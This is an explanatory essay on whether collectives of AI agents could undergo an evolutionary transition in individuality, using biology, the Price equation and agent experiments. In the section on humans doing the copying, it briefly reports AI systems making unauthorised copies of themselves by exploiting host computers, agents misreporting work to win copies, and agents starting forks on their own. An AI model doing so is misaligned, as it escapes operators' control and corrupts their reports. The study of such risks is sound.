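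In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg describe a looser arrangement in which humans would supply reproduction and energy and AI would serve as the information hub. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, lists early signs of this, including AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers and people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. These signs of influence and dependence don't yet show that human–AI units leave offspring units.

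Offspring are central to the most recent version of the argument. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, separates three routes by which AI might contribute to a transition:

- AI systems persist and accumulate improvements without reproducing, and so change the conditions under which people evolve. Rainey calls this "persistence without descent".
- AI systems form reproducing lineages of their own and then become partners of humans, much as separate microbes combined in the complex cell.
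- Children inherit AI systems from their parents, as in the device example.

Replicating AI or inherited AI could lead to a joint individual, because the human–AI unit can then leave offspring. Persistent AI cannot lead to one by itself, however much people come to depend on it.

A swarm with no humans in it could also persist without reproducing. Suppose an operator runs one collective of 100 agents for ten years, with new weights every few months and a notebook that keeps improving. The collective would change a lot, but it would have no offspring, so there would be no population of such collectives for selection to act on.

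*A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve by natural selection even if its members never reproduce, provided that their interactions with the environment change which variants are common. On this account, ten long-lived collectives could undergo selection as the less durable ones failed. But a transition produces a unit that reproduces as a whole, so durability alone would not make any of the ten an individual in the sense used here.

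Businesses are an intermediate case. They vary and compete, but Rainey points out that they do not ordinarily reproduce. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt argues that AI agents could change this. Copying an organisation is expensive now because someone has to train new staff and rebuild its structure. If agents held most of an organisation's knowledge, the owner could copy them and hire people only where necessary. A firm of 20 people and 200 agents, for example, could copy 200 of its 220 members into a new firm.

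Schönfeldt describes these results as preliminary, and they rest on theory rather than observed firms. The proposal is closer to a swarm than the device example is, because an organisation reproduces, along with its division of labour. But the new firm's employees are not descended from the old firm's, so only the agents and the structure pass from parent to offspring.

### Which arguments concern AI alone

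Other authors leave humans out of the candidate unit. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in 2026. Its abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve by natural selection. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory of transitions to groups of learning agents and examines how a collective can shape what its members experience, and therefore what they learn.

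| Work | Candidate unit | How the unit would reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman | Lineage of emulations or other software | Copying of saved states |
| Rainey (2023) | Person with an AI device | Parents have a child and copy the device's contents |
| Rainey and Hochberg (2025) | Humans with AI as information hub | Humans supply the reproduction |
| Schönfeldt | Organisation of people and agents | Copying of agents and hiring of people |
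| *Evolvable AI* (2026) | AI systems | Copying by humans or by the systems themselves |
| Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues | Group of learning agents | Left open, since the subject is learning |

According to Rainey's 2023 paper, the main difficulty for units made of relatives is explaining how the collective reproduces, and heredity then follows from how it does so. For units made of unlike partners, the difficulty is explaining how the partners come to be inherited together. A person and a device are unlike partners, and the imagined law solves their problem by tying the device's copying to the person's reproduction. The law would not help forks of one model, which are more like relatives and still need a way for the whole collective to reproduce.

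Warnings about joint units of humans and AI do not apply to a swarm of AI agents either, because the swarm has no human parts. Rainey's 2026 paper suggests that humans in a joint unit could end up like mitochondria, which descend from a free-living bacterium and now supply the complex cell with energy under the control of its nucleus.

### When humans do the copying and selecting

The most obvious objection to treating agents as an evolving population is that people decide which ones to copy, so any change is engineering rather than evolution. Animal breeding is the natural comparison. An essay published by Human Progress treats human control over reproduction as the mark of domestication. Animals that escape and regain control over their reproduction are feral, and house cats are only partly domesticated.

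The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich apply this distinction to AI in *The Selfish Machine*. They argue that AI systems are domesticated, and would become dangerous in a Darwinian way only if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision. *Evolvable AI* similarly distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

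Two programs illustrate the difference between blind evolution and breeding. In Tierra, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and parasites have evolved without anyone selecting for them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite themselves, but people chose the coding tests that largely decide which agents produce offspring. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry classes the Darwin Gödel Machine as breeding but accepts that breeding and blind evolution both meet Lewontin's minimal conditions. Neither side denies that a bred population evolves, so the dispute is about how dangerous the process is and who controls it.

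In an experiment in Rainey's 2023 paper, human selection on whole communities of bacteria outweighed selection among the cells inside them. Researchers started 60 communities in separate wells, each with equal numbers of green and red bacteria that differed only in a fluorescent protein. Every 48 hours they chose 30 communities and used two samples of about 100 cells from each to start 60 new ones. When they chose at random, green cells had taken over every community after 35 rounds because they grew faster. When they chose the communities closest to an equal mix, mixed communities survived. If an operator copies only the best collectives of agents, that selection could likewise outweigh selection among the agents inside them.

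However, human selection doesn't guarantee the result that humans want. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) considers AI systems that design their successors. Humans control the systems' fitness by deciding which ones get computing resources, but the systems determine what their descendants are like.

Suppose half the agents in a population are careful and half are quick. The operator prefers careful agents and so lets each one write two successors, while each quick agent writes one. Quick agents always write quick successors, but only 60% of a careful agent's successors are careful. If *x* is the current careful share, careful agents write 2*x* successors per agent in the population and quick agents write 1 − *x*, for a total of 1 + *x*. Of these, 1.2*x* are careful, so the careful share in the next generation is 1.2*x*/(1 + *x*). The share falls from 50% to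 40% in one generation, then to 34%, and eventually settles at 20%, even though the operator favours careful agents throughout.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also worry that developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it escape control, whereas farmers bred animals for traits that had little to do with whether people could control them. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. Boudry also denies that many users with different aims amount to an ecosystem, since thousands of farmers and dog owners with different aims were still breeders. *Domesticated, not feral*, a letter published in July 2026, condenses this case.

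Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, and others in which they exploited weaknesses in host computers to make unauthorised copies of themselves. They add that rare, catastrophic failures are hard to test for because developers can judge complex systems only by how they behave. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders always selected visible traits without understanding what produced them, and that a deployed model's future copies don't depend on how well it deceives anyone.

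An investigator can check whether agents' future copies depend on deception in a particular deployment. They do if the operator copies the agents that score best and agents can raise their scores by misreporting their work. The self-copying experiments also matter here, because a company's policy on copying may not describe all the copying that takes place. A swarm could be partly domesticated, like house cats, if the operator starts 950 of its forks and the agents start another 50 on their own.

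Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, rejects biological metaphors for engineered systems because people are responsible for what they build in a way they are not responsible for evolution. This is a good reason not to excuse an operator with "the agents evolved that way", since the operator chose the copying rule. But the operator's responsibility does not affect whether a given rule will make a trait spread.

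### Forks that never lived alone

A transition joins units that once reproduced separately. But an operator may create a fork inside a swarm and switch it off there, so that it never works or reproduces alone. A critic could say that such a fork gives up nothing by belonging to the swarm, so no transition has occurred.

Zooids and worker bees never lived alone either, but their ancestors did. It is the lineage's independence that matters, so the relevant evidence is whether earlier agents in the line ran and multiplied on their own. Those ancestors need not have copied themselves unaided, since viruses evolve even though they rely on a host cell's machinery to reproduce.

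Rainey (2026) gives a further reply, based on cases where the parts arise inside an existing lineage. Transmissible cancers, such as the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils, began as an animal's own cells and became separate lineages that spread between animals. In experiments with microbes, mutant cells that exploited a group could become the means by which new groups formed. Rainey concludes that whether the parts originated inside or outside a lineage matters less than whether reproduction and heredity now work at the level of the whole.

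Suppose two collectives are identical today, and the operator copies each only as a whole. The operator copied the first collective's agents singly for a year before changing the rule, but has copied the second's only as a group since the first day. Both could now be evolutionary individuals, but selection moved from the members to the collective only in the first, because the second was designed that way from the start. The objection therefore limits the word "transition" to collectives with a history like the first's, but it doesn't prevent a swarm from being an individual.

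### Learned information and the case of human society

A collective's notebook contains what its agents learned while working. Lewontin allowed for cultural inheritance, so this knowledge could count as heredity, though a critic might call it experience because a blacksmith's children don't inherit strong arms. *Evolvable AI* treats learned traits as a reason to expect faster evolution. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, evolvable systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations.

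Whether evolutionary theory applies depends on where the learned information goes. Rainey describes the improvement of a persistent AI system as non-Darwinian and compares it to Lamarckian inheritance, in which organisms pass on traits they acquired during life. The information in such a system stays in one continuing unit. But Rainey counts the learned contents of a device as inherited when parents copy them to a child's device. The information then passes from a parent unit to an offspring unit, which may resemble its parent more than it resembles other units.

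Biologists have had a similar argument about human society. Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, proposes that society is undergoing a transition through culture, and tracks three measures over the past 12,000 years:

- The largest society grew from hundreds of people to more than a billion.
- The number of occupations rose from between two and four among hunter-gatherers to more than ten in the first Mesopotamian cities and several hundred in the Roman Empire. A current American list has 5,412.
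- Small groups lost the ability to leave and survive in complete isolation, probably when the first cities formed.

Carmel found the same three changes in the origins of animals and insect colonies, but acknowledges that each could have other causes. Human society has also never had the specialisation that came first in the biological cases, between members that reproduce and members that do not. Carmel, drawing on the biologist Eva Jablonka, argues that a cultural transition does not need this division, because societies can become more complex through changes in their members' behaviour, without some people or societies out-reproducing others.

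Rainey's more basic objection is that human societies do not leave offspring societies that resemble them, whereas beehives do. One society may expand and replace another, but Rainey compares this to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain, not to reproduction. Ideas also spread between societies, which makes a society's successors resemble it less.

Carmel's evidence therefore supports growing dependence and division of labour much better than it supports reproduction by whole societies. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a smaller rival candidate, the "sociont", which is a closed group of people together with its own culture. Proponents think socionts emerged more than half a million years ago. Choosing this smaller unit solves part of the problem, because a closed group can keep its culture distinct, but the group would still have to produce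 new groups that inherit that culture.

A swarm could keep its notes to itself or share them with other swarms. Suppose a new swarm starts with a copy of its parent's 1,000 notes, and its agents add 500 more on the first day. If its notebook stays separate, two-thirds of the notes still come from the parent. If it is one of ten swarms that each write 500 notes that day and share them all, its notebook gains 5,000 notes, and the parent's make up only a sixth. Learned information can be inherited in either case, but widespread sharing soon makes the offspring of different swarms hard to tell apart.

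### What must be true before the tests are worth running

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a screening question for regulators: "Can this system become a lineage?" They would check whether a system can create new instances, whether its prompts, memories or code persist in those instances, whether these can change, whether some variants do better than others, and whether the system has access to tools, networks or other outside resources.

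Outside access matters for risk, but not for individuality, since programs in a sealed simulation can evolve as well. For a swarm, the four tests are worth running if the deployment meets these conditions:

1. Copying repeats. New agents or new collectives come from existing ones over several rounds. A swarm that solves one problem and then shuts down has no later generation to examine.
2. Copies inherit differences. The notes, prompts or weights that pass to a copy must vary from one source to another. If ten collectives all restart from the same blank notebook and the same weights, whatever distinguished them is lost.
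3. The differences affect copying or survival. The operator might copy the collectives with the best results, or agents with certain habits might start more forks. If the operator chooses at random, the mix may change by luck, but no trait has an advantage.
4. The copying rule stays the same for several rounds, since a verdict covers only the rule and period examined.

Meeting these conditions does not settle whether the agents or the collectives are the individuals. The conditions can hold even if humans control the copying and the agents have no wish to survive.

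Checking them requires records of descent. Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agent systems to keep such records for prompts, memory states, tool libraries, merged models and deployment settings. For the ten collectives, the records would show which notebooks and agents descended from which. They would also need to show who or what started the copying, and why the operator kept some collectives and shut down others.

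## Testing whether the collective reproduces and passes on its traits

To pass the test of reproduction, whole collectives must produce new collectives, and these must resemble their parents more than they resemble other collectives. An investigator can't check either condition without first deciding where one collective ends and another begins.

### Who belongs to a collective

Shared weights don't settle which agents belong to a collective, because rival collectives can run on the same model. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems of coding agents that both ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and later on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents in one system learned nothing from agents in the other. Sorting agents by weights would put them all in one collective, and would split a collective in two whenever an operator upgraded half of its agents.

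Access to memory is a better guide, because the memory holds much of what a collective could pass on. The investigator can list every agent and use the access logs to see which stores it reads and which it writes to. Suppose 100 agents both read and write a notebook, 20 only read it to answer customers' questions, and 10 only write to it, as an error logger does. The 100 are clearly members. The 20 readers use the notebook's contents but can't change what a new collective would inherit, so they are more like customers. The 10 writers are harder to classify, because they change the notebook but nothing in it affects them. The investigator can run the later tests with and without these writers, and should distrust any conclusion that depends on whether they are included.

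What agents do matters more than what they have permission to do. An agent that is allowed to write in two notebooks, but has put 380 of its 400 notes in one, belongs to that notebook's collective. A company handbook that all ten collectives read doesn't join them into one if no agent can edit it. But if the agents of two collectives regularly write in both notebooks, they are probably one collective with two notebooks.

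Biofilms, which are layers of microbes that grow on surfaces, raise a similar problem. Ereshefsky and Pedroso (2013) point out that the cells of a biofilm interact in many ways and pass DNA to one another, which makes it hard to treat each cell as just part of the others' environment. It is also hard to treat agents this way when they constantly rewrite each other's notes.

### Growth, persistence and reproduction

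Godfrey-Smith (2009) observes in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* that we can talk about fitness and heritability only if we can tell whether one organism is the parent of another. With a swarm, growth is easy to mistake for reproduction. Suppose a collective of 100 agents becomes 200. If all 200 use the original notebook, the collective has grown. If the operator splits them between two notebooks that stay synchronised, it has still only grown, because every change to one notebook reaches the other. It has reproduced only if the notebooks can diverge, so that one collective could improve or fail without the other.

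When an operator restores a crashed collective from last night's backup, there is one collective before and one after, so the collective has persisted. If the operator instead starts the backup while the original is still running, the collective has reproduced.

If an operator starts every collective from the same stored template with an empty notebook, no collective is the parent of another, however often the operator deletes them and starts new ones.

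Some authors think persistence can take the place of reproduction. The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard has argued that fitness should be understood in terms of persistence, partly because of organisms such as aspen groves, which spread from a shared root system and are hard to divide into parents and offspring. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle has argued that selection could act through survival alone, perhaps even on the biosphere, although there is only one.

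Differential survival can change a population by removing bad variants, but reproduction also lets good ones accumulate. Suppose three of ten collectives check their notes before saving them, while the other seven fill up with errors until the operator shuts them down. All three survivors check their notes. If each has a 1% chance per month of developing another useful habit, the chance that at least one does so in a given month is about 3%. If the operator had filled the seven empty places with copies of the survivors, the chance would be almost 10%, and the new habit could then spread through further copying.

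Persistence can still be a fair measure of success if survivors replace the collectives that die. In *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025) measured the fitness of bacterial collectives as their chance of avoiding extinction, because every survivor had an equal chance of replacing a collective that had died. If four of ten collectives die under such a rule, each of the six survivors leaves an average of 1.67 collectives in the next round, counting itself. The investigator therefore needs to know what, if anything, replaces the collectives that die.

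### Two ways to found a new collective

Godfrey-Smith uses three scales to rate collectives that reproduce. The bottleneck scale measures how few parts a new collective starts from. Reproductive specialisation measures how far the founding of new collectives is limited to some of the parts. Integration measures how much the parts divide the work, depend on each other and hold together as a whole. Humans score high on all three, and a herd of buffalo scores low.

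Suppose an operator wants to found a daughter of a collective that has 100 agents and 10,000 notes. The operator could copy everything. Alternatively, the operator could take one agent and a digest of 200 notes, and let the daughter fork its own agents and write its own notes until it reaches full size. (Anthropic's Dreams process, which condenses old notes and transcripts into a new store, could write such a digest.)

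| Scale | Copying everything | One agent and a digest |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Low: 100 agents and 10,000 notes pass to the daughter | High: one agent and 200 notes pass to the daughter |
| Reproductive specialisation | Low: every agent is a founder | Low if any agent may be the founder, high if the same kind of agent always is |
| Integration | Depends on how the collective works, not on how it began | Depends on how the collective works, not on how it began |

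The bottleneck shifts variation from within collectives to between them, where selection among collectives can act on it. Suppose five of the 100 agents have picked up a habit of claiming credit for others' work, and the habit is in their own contexts rather than the notebook. If the operator copies everything, each daughter has five agents with the habit. If the operator seeds each daughter from one agent chosen at random, about 19 in 20 daughters start without the habit, and in the rest every agent has it.

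A narrow start also lets small changes have large effects. One altered line among 10,000 notes will probably make little difference, but the same line in a digest of 200 notes could influence the 9,800 that the daughter swarm later writes. Godfrey-Smith values bottlenecks partly because they make development begin afresh, which lets one mutation alter the whole organism. But a digest leaves things out, so a daughter swarm may resemble its parent less.

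Ereshefsky and Pedroso think this account of individuals is too restrictive. Biofilms have repeatable life cycles and interact with their environment as a unit, yet they have no reproductive bottleneck and no clear parents and offspring. This objection is a good reason not to fail a swarm merely because the operator copies everything, but a weaker reason to drop the requirement for clear parents and offspring. If swarms form, work and dissolve in a regular cycle but nobody can say which swarm came from which, nobody can tell whether a successful swarm passes on what made it successful.

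### Measuring resemblance between parents and daughters

Once the investigator knows which collective founded which, they can measure heredity. The trait they measure should affect copying, such as a score out of 100 on a fixed set of tasks. Suppose four parent collectives score 60, 70, 80 and 90, and their daughters score 68, 72, 78 and 82, in the same order.

Parents and daughters both average 75. The parents differ from that average by −15, −5, 5 and 15 points, and their daughters by −7, −3, 3 and 7. Multiplying each parent's difference by its daughter's and adding the results gives 105 + 15 + 15 + 105 = 240. Squaring the parents' differences and adding them gives 500. The slope of the line that best predicts daughters' scores from their parents' scores is 240 ÷ 500 = 0.48, so if a parent scores 10 points above average, its daughter is expected to score 4.8 points above average.

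The slope also predicts how well selection will work. If the operator copies only the two best parents, their average of 85 is 10 points above the mean, so the next generation should average about 79.8. Those parents' daughters actually average 80. If the slope were zero, copying only the best parents would not raise the next generation's average.

In *Simulating selection and evolution at the community level using common garden data*, Shuster, Keith and Whitham (2022) apply this reasoning to the communities of insects and other arthropods that live on trees of different genotypes. They favoured communities with high or low scores on a measure of species composition, and expected the heritability of that score to predict how far it would shift. A common garden is a plot where all the trees grow in the same conditions, so that relatives don't look alike merely because they grew in similar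 places. Tests of agent collectives need similarly uniform conditions. If the operator gives the easy customers to the best collective and later to its daughter, the two will get similar scores even if the daughter inherited nothing.

A complete copy matches its parent perfectly on the first day, so the investigator should also wait to compare them until the daughter has done enough work of its own to drift. Four pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, because chance alone would put four daughters in the same order as their parents one time in 24.

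### Swapping the notebooks

A slope of 0.48 shows that daughters resemble their parents, but it doesn't show what they inherit. Every collective has the same weights, so the weights can't explain why daughters resemble their own parents more than other collectives' parents. The resemblance could come from the notebooks, from the contexts and instructions that each agent carries, or from both together.

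To find out, the investigator can found extra daughters with the notebook from one lineage and the agents from another. Suppose the daughters of the best and worst parents, which scored 82 and 68, give these results:

| | Notebook from the best lineage | Notebook from the worst lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Agents from the best lineage | 82 | 70 |
| Agents from the worst lineage | 80 | 68 |

Changing the notebook moves the score by 12 points whichever agents use it, while changing the agents moves it by 2. The notebook therefore accounts for 12 of the 14 points that separate the two lineages. Testing another pair of daughters with blank notebooks would show how well a collective performs with the common weights but no inherited notes. If they score about 64, even the worst lineage inherits something useful.

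A collective can be an individual even if its notebook carries much of the inherited difference between it and other collectives, as long as the operator copies each notebook together with its agents. Genes carry much of the inherited difference between animals, and the animals are still individuals. So the notebook's role in inheritance doesn't show that only the notebooks are evolving and the agents merely read them. That objection would also fail if both mixed collectives scored 60, below either original, because performance would then depend on pairing the agents with their own notebook.

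The investigator can also swap the model weights. Weng and colleagues did this with a single agent that had rewritten its own tools and working methods. They ran it on several GPT and Claude models, and it beat the original agent on every one. The improvements were in the code around the model, so they could remain when the weights changed.

### Scaffolds

Selection among collectives requires collectives that already reproduce, so it can't explain how collectives first began to reproduce. One proposed solution is scaffolding, in which the environment causes collectives to reproduce.

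*Individuality Through Ecology* describes an environment with separate patches of food. Cells grow on a patch and die when the food runs out, but some occasionally disperse to empty patches. Suppose one cell founds each patch. Fast cells double every hour, run out of food after 10 hours at 1,024 cells, and then halve in number every hour. Slow cells double every two hours and reach 1,024 after 20 hours. If wind scatters the cells after 6 hours, a fast patch has 64 cells to disperse and a slow patch has 8. After 20 hours, a fast patch has one cell left and a slow patch has 1,024. A long wait therefore favours slow growth, even though fast cells would win in any patch that held both. The cells have no mechanism for reproducing as a group, but the spacing of the food and the timing of the wind are enough to make the groups reproduce.

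Heredity can also begin outside the collective and become part of it. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity* (Doulcier, Lambert and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation of 1,000 communities of red and blue cells, each founded by 15 cells from a parent community. In every generation, the simulation removed the 200 communities furthest from an equal mix and replaced them with daughters of the others. At first, balanced parents rarely had balanced daughters, because red cells grew faster. By generation 9,000, the cells had evolved to restrain one another's growth in a way that returned a community to an equal mix from almost any starting ratio.

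After the researchers stopped selecting, communities of the original cells lost one colour or the other in fewer than 10 generations. The evolved communities stayed mixed, and remained stable for more than 200 generations even when new mutations could arise. A collective that passes on little today might pass on much more after many rounds of selection, so heredity is worth measuring more than once.

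When parents hardly differ from one another, the slope can be close to zero even if every daughter closely resembles its parent. The evolved communities had this problem, since almost all of them were about half red. An investigator should therefore also measure how much daughters differ from their parents.

### Bacterial mats that learned to reproduce

An experiment with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* applied a scaffold to living cells. In an undisturbed vial of broth, some mutants make a glue that holds daughter cells together, and they form a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Other mutants then arise that live in the mat but make no glue. These cheats multiply at the expense of the rest until the mat collapses. Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, investigated whether the cheats could serve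 as the mat's reproductive cells, much as eggs and sperm do for an animal.

In the first phase of each generation, one glue-making type founded a mat, which had to stay intact for six days and produce some cheats. In the second phase, the researchers moved only the cheats to a fresh vial, where they had three days to give rise to glue-makers again. One colony of the most common glue-making type then founded the next mat. In a first trial, all 120 lines had died out by the sixth generation, mostly because they failed to produce cheats in time.

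In the main experiment, the researchers divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. About five lines per population failed in each generation, and the researchers replaced each one with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor from the same population. After ten generations, the evolved lines left more new mats than their ancestors did, but their mats contained fewer cells. The lines had improved at the expense of their cells, which Hammerschmidt and colleagues call fitness decoupling. *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022) examines the limits of that metaphor.

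A control experiment used the same selection among lines, but glue-makers founded both phases and the researchers discarded the cheats. Those lines also left more mats after ten generations, but their cells had improved too, which was enough to explain why the lines did better. Both experiments had selection among lines and a very narrow bottleneck, so these were not sufficient to make the collective improve at its cells' expense. The difference in results came from the alternation between a working phase and a seed phase.

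The statistical evidence for the improvement in the main experiment was modest (p = 0.039), but the genetics support it. The most successful line had evolved a way to switch the glue on and off. A mutation in a DNA repair gene made copying errors more common in a run of seven identical DNA letters inside a gene that controls the glue. Gaining a letter turned the glue off, and losing it turned the glue back on. This let the line move quickly between mat and seeds, and its descendants took over all eight places in their population.

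In the 2025 follow-up, Doulcier and colleagues ran this line for ten more generations, alongside a version with the mutation repaired. Lines with the switch went extinct less often. In larger vials, where mats collapsed more easily, bacteria that had started without the switch evolved one through a mutation in a different repair gene. This makes it less likely that the original switch was an accident with no bearing on the lines' success.

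### Is the operator a scaffold?

An operator who repeatedly copies whole deployments acts as a scaffold. Separate notebooks keep the collectives distinct, each copy counts as offspring, and the copied notes make the offspring resemble their parents. If the operator also copies some deployments more than others because of how they perform, the collectives pass the test for as long as the operator keeps doing so.

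The control experiment with the mats suggests a limit to what this will achieve. An operator who copies everything founds each new collective from the same working agents, much as glue-makers founded both phases in the control. Any improvement in the collectives may then come only from better agents. Founding daughters from a digest would be closer to the main experiment, because a collective would have to be good both at its work and at writing a digest from which a new collective can grow. This is an analogy between bacteria and software, not a forecast.

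An investigator can test how much the collectives depend on the scaffold by removing it. *Bacteria evolve macroscopic multicellularity* reports such a test. Researchers had bred clusters of bacteria by breaking up each one and moving a small piece to fresh food. When they then put evolved bacteria where the cells could reach fresh food by themselves, old clusters gave rise to new ones without anyone moving them.

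Collectives may lose the traits they evolved when the environment returns to its original state. *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) models cells that live on patches of food and either divide or leave for another patch. When each cell had a fixed chance of dividing, that chance tracked the food supply and returned to its old value when the original conditions returned. When cells could sense how crowded their patch was, the new behaviour lasted. For this to happen, the old and new behaviours must both be stable in the original environment, with worse options in between. The temporary conditions, or scaffold, let the population get past those worse options, which it couldn't otherwise do.

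Digests could have this property. Writing one wastes time if new agents don't read it, as does looking for one that nobody has written. An operator who requires both for a while could establish habits that neither writers nor readers gain by dropping. To check, the operator would lift the requirement, stop copying whole deployments and allow agents to start new ones. If the agents still prepare a digest and found a complete daughter collective, the collective has its own means of reproduction. If they only start single forks, the operator was supplying the means of reproduction.

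### Group-Evolving Agents

Weng and colleagues present their system as one in which the group, not the single agent, is the fundamental unit of evolution. Its agents are coding programs that can rewrite everything about themselves except the underlying model. An archive stores every working agent, and each round has five steps:

1. The system gives every agent in the archive a score, which is its success rate on coding tasks multiplied by the square root of its novelty. Novelty is how much the set of tasks it solves differs, on average, from those of the four agents most like it.
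2. The two agents with the highest scores become the parent group.
3. The system pools their records, including their past changes to their own code and the logs of a task that each failed.
4. Each parent studies the pool and modifies its own code, which produces one child per parent.
5. Children that run and can do basic coding enter the archive.

The researchers tested the system on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that people have confirmed to be solvable. Its success rate rose from 20.0% to 71.0% after 30 rounds, or 60 children. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which each agent learns only from its own record, reached 56.7% with the same number of children. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the group system reached 88.3% and the Darwin Gödel Machine version 68.3%. The group system's best agent drew on 17 earlier agents and combined eight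 of the nine most useful new tools, while the other system's best agent drew on 9 and combined five.

Sharing experience evidently helped the agents improve. But step 1 scores agents one at a time, and no step scores a group. Suppose the archive holds two past groups, one made up of A and B and the other of C and D:

| Agent | Past group | Success rate | Novelty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
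| B | First | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| C | Second | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| D | Second | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The first group has the better average success rate, at 0.60 against 0.45. A system that selected groups would probably choose A and B, but this one chooses C and A, which may never have worked together. Their two children enter the archive separately, and the next round may pair either of them with any other agent. A group produces a batch of children, but those children don't stay together as a group that can produce another batch. Only individual agents have family trees, so an investigator has no parent and daughter groups to compare.

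One could instead treat the whole archive as the collective, since every new group comes from it. The archive gains members and lasts for the whole run, but it never produces a second archive, so it does not reproduce.

Weng and colleagues might not object to this conclusion. They argue that AI agents need not follow biological patterns of evolution, and they see it as an advantage that agents can combine their skills "without the constraints of reproduction or lineage". Their group learns as a unit, but for it to reproduce as one, the system would have to score pairs on their joint results, store each pair with its pooled record, and create new pairs from old ones.

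## Measuring whether competition among members is suppressed

A collective can produce daughter collectives that resemble it even while its members compete with one another. The test for suppressed competition therefore compares selection within collectives with selection between them. Biologists often make this comparison with George Price's equation from the early 1970s.

### Price's equation in plain steps

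Suppose some agents, called contributors, test each note before writing it to the shared notebook. Every reader benefits from tested notes, but testing leaves contributors less time for the work that the operator rewards with copies. Each contributor has a score *z* of 1 and every other agent has a score of 0, so the average score is the contributors' share of all agents. Let *w* be the number of copies an agent leaves in the next round.

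If every copy keeps its parent's habit, four steps give the change in the contributors' share:

1. Each agent adds *w* agents to the next round, of which *w* × *z* are contributors.
2. The contributors' new share is the average of *w* × *z* divided by the average of *w*.
3. The change is this new share minus the old one, which is the average of *z*.
4. Multiplying both sides by the average of *w* gives: average *w* × change = average of (*w* × *z*) − average *w* × average *z*.

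The right-hand side is the covariance of *w* and *z*. It is positive if contributors leave more copies than other agents, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if they leave the same number.

Copies may also gain or lose the habit, and Price's full equation has another term for this. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) calls the covariance "selection" and the other term "transmission". The equation is true by definition, and critics have compared it to telling a football team to win by scoring more goals. Gardner replies that the equation is useful because it defines selection and separates it from everything else that changes a population.

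One more step separates the two levels. In a collective whose members leave *W* copies on average and whose share of contributors is *p*, the average of *w* × *z* equals *W* × *p* plus the covariance of *w* and *z* inside that collective. Averaging over collectives of equal size and subtracting as in step 4 gives:

average *w* × change = covariance of *W* and *p* among collectives + average covariance of *w* and *z* inside collectives

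The covariance among collectives measures between-collective selection, and the average covariance within them measures within-collective selection. If the collectives differ in size, each is weighted by its number of members.

### Two collectives of 100 forks

Suppose two collectives, A and B, each contain 100 forked agents. The fraction of contributors, *p*, is 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. An agent leaves 1 + 2*p* copies on average, or 0.5 fewer if it is a contributor.

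| | Collective A | Collective B |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors' share before copying | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| Copies per contributor | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Copies per other agent | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Average copies per agent | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Contributors' share after copying | 0.764 | 0.138 |

The 200 agents average 1.75 copies each. A's average is 0.45 copies higher, and its share of contributors is 0.3 above the average share. B is below both averages by the same amounts. The between-collective term is therefore 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135. The covariance is 0.8 × 2.1 − 0.8 × 2.2 = −0.08 inside A and 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 1.3 = −0.08 inside B, so the within-collective term is −0.08.

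The two terms add up to 0.055. Dividing by 1.75 gives a change of 0.031, so contributors' share of all agents rises from 0.500 to 0.531. Counting the agents directly gives the same result, since 186 of the 350 agents in the next round are contributors. Their share falls within both collectives but rises overall because the collective with more contributors grows faster.

If both collectives keep growing under the same rule, the contributors' overall share rises to 0.564 after two rounds and 0.578 after three, then falls to 0.566 after four. By then almost all the agents belong to A, where the share of contributors has dropped from 0.80 to 0.62. A rise in the contributors' overall share over one round is therefore weak evidence that competition among members is suppressed. *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model* applies the same split to simulated colonies of altruists. Selection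 within colonies tended to work against altruism, so selection among colonies had to offset this for altruism to persist.

If the operator instead gives every member of a collective the same number of copies, 2.2 in A and 1.3 in B, the within-collective term falls to zero and the between-collective term stays at 0.135. Contributors' overall share rises to 0.577 in one round. Their share stays at 0.8 inside A and 0.2 inside B, so the later decline does not occur. On Clarke's scale from 0 to 1, equal copying raises the between-collective share of selection from 0.63 to 1 (ignoring the minus sign of the within-collective term).

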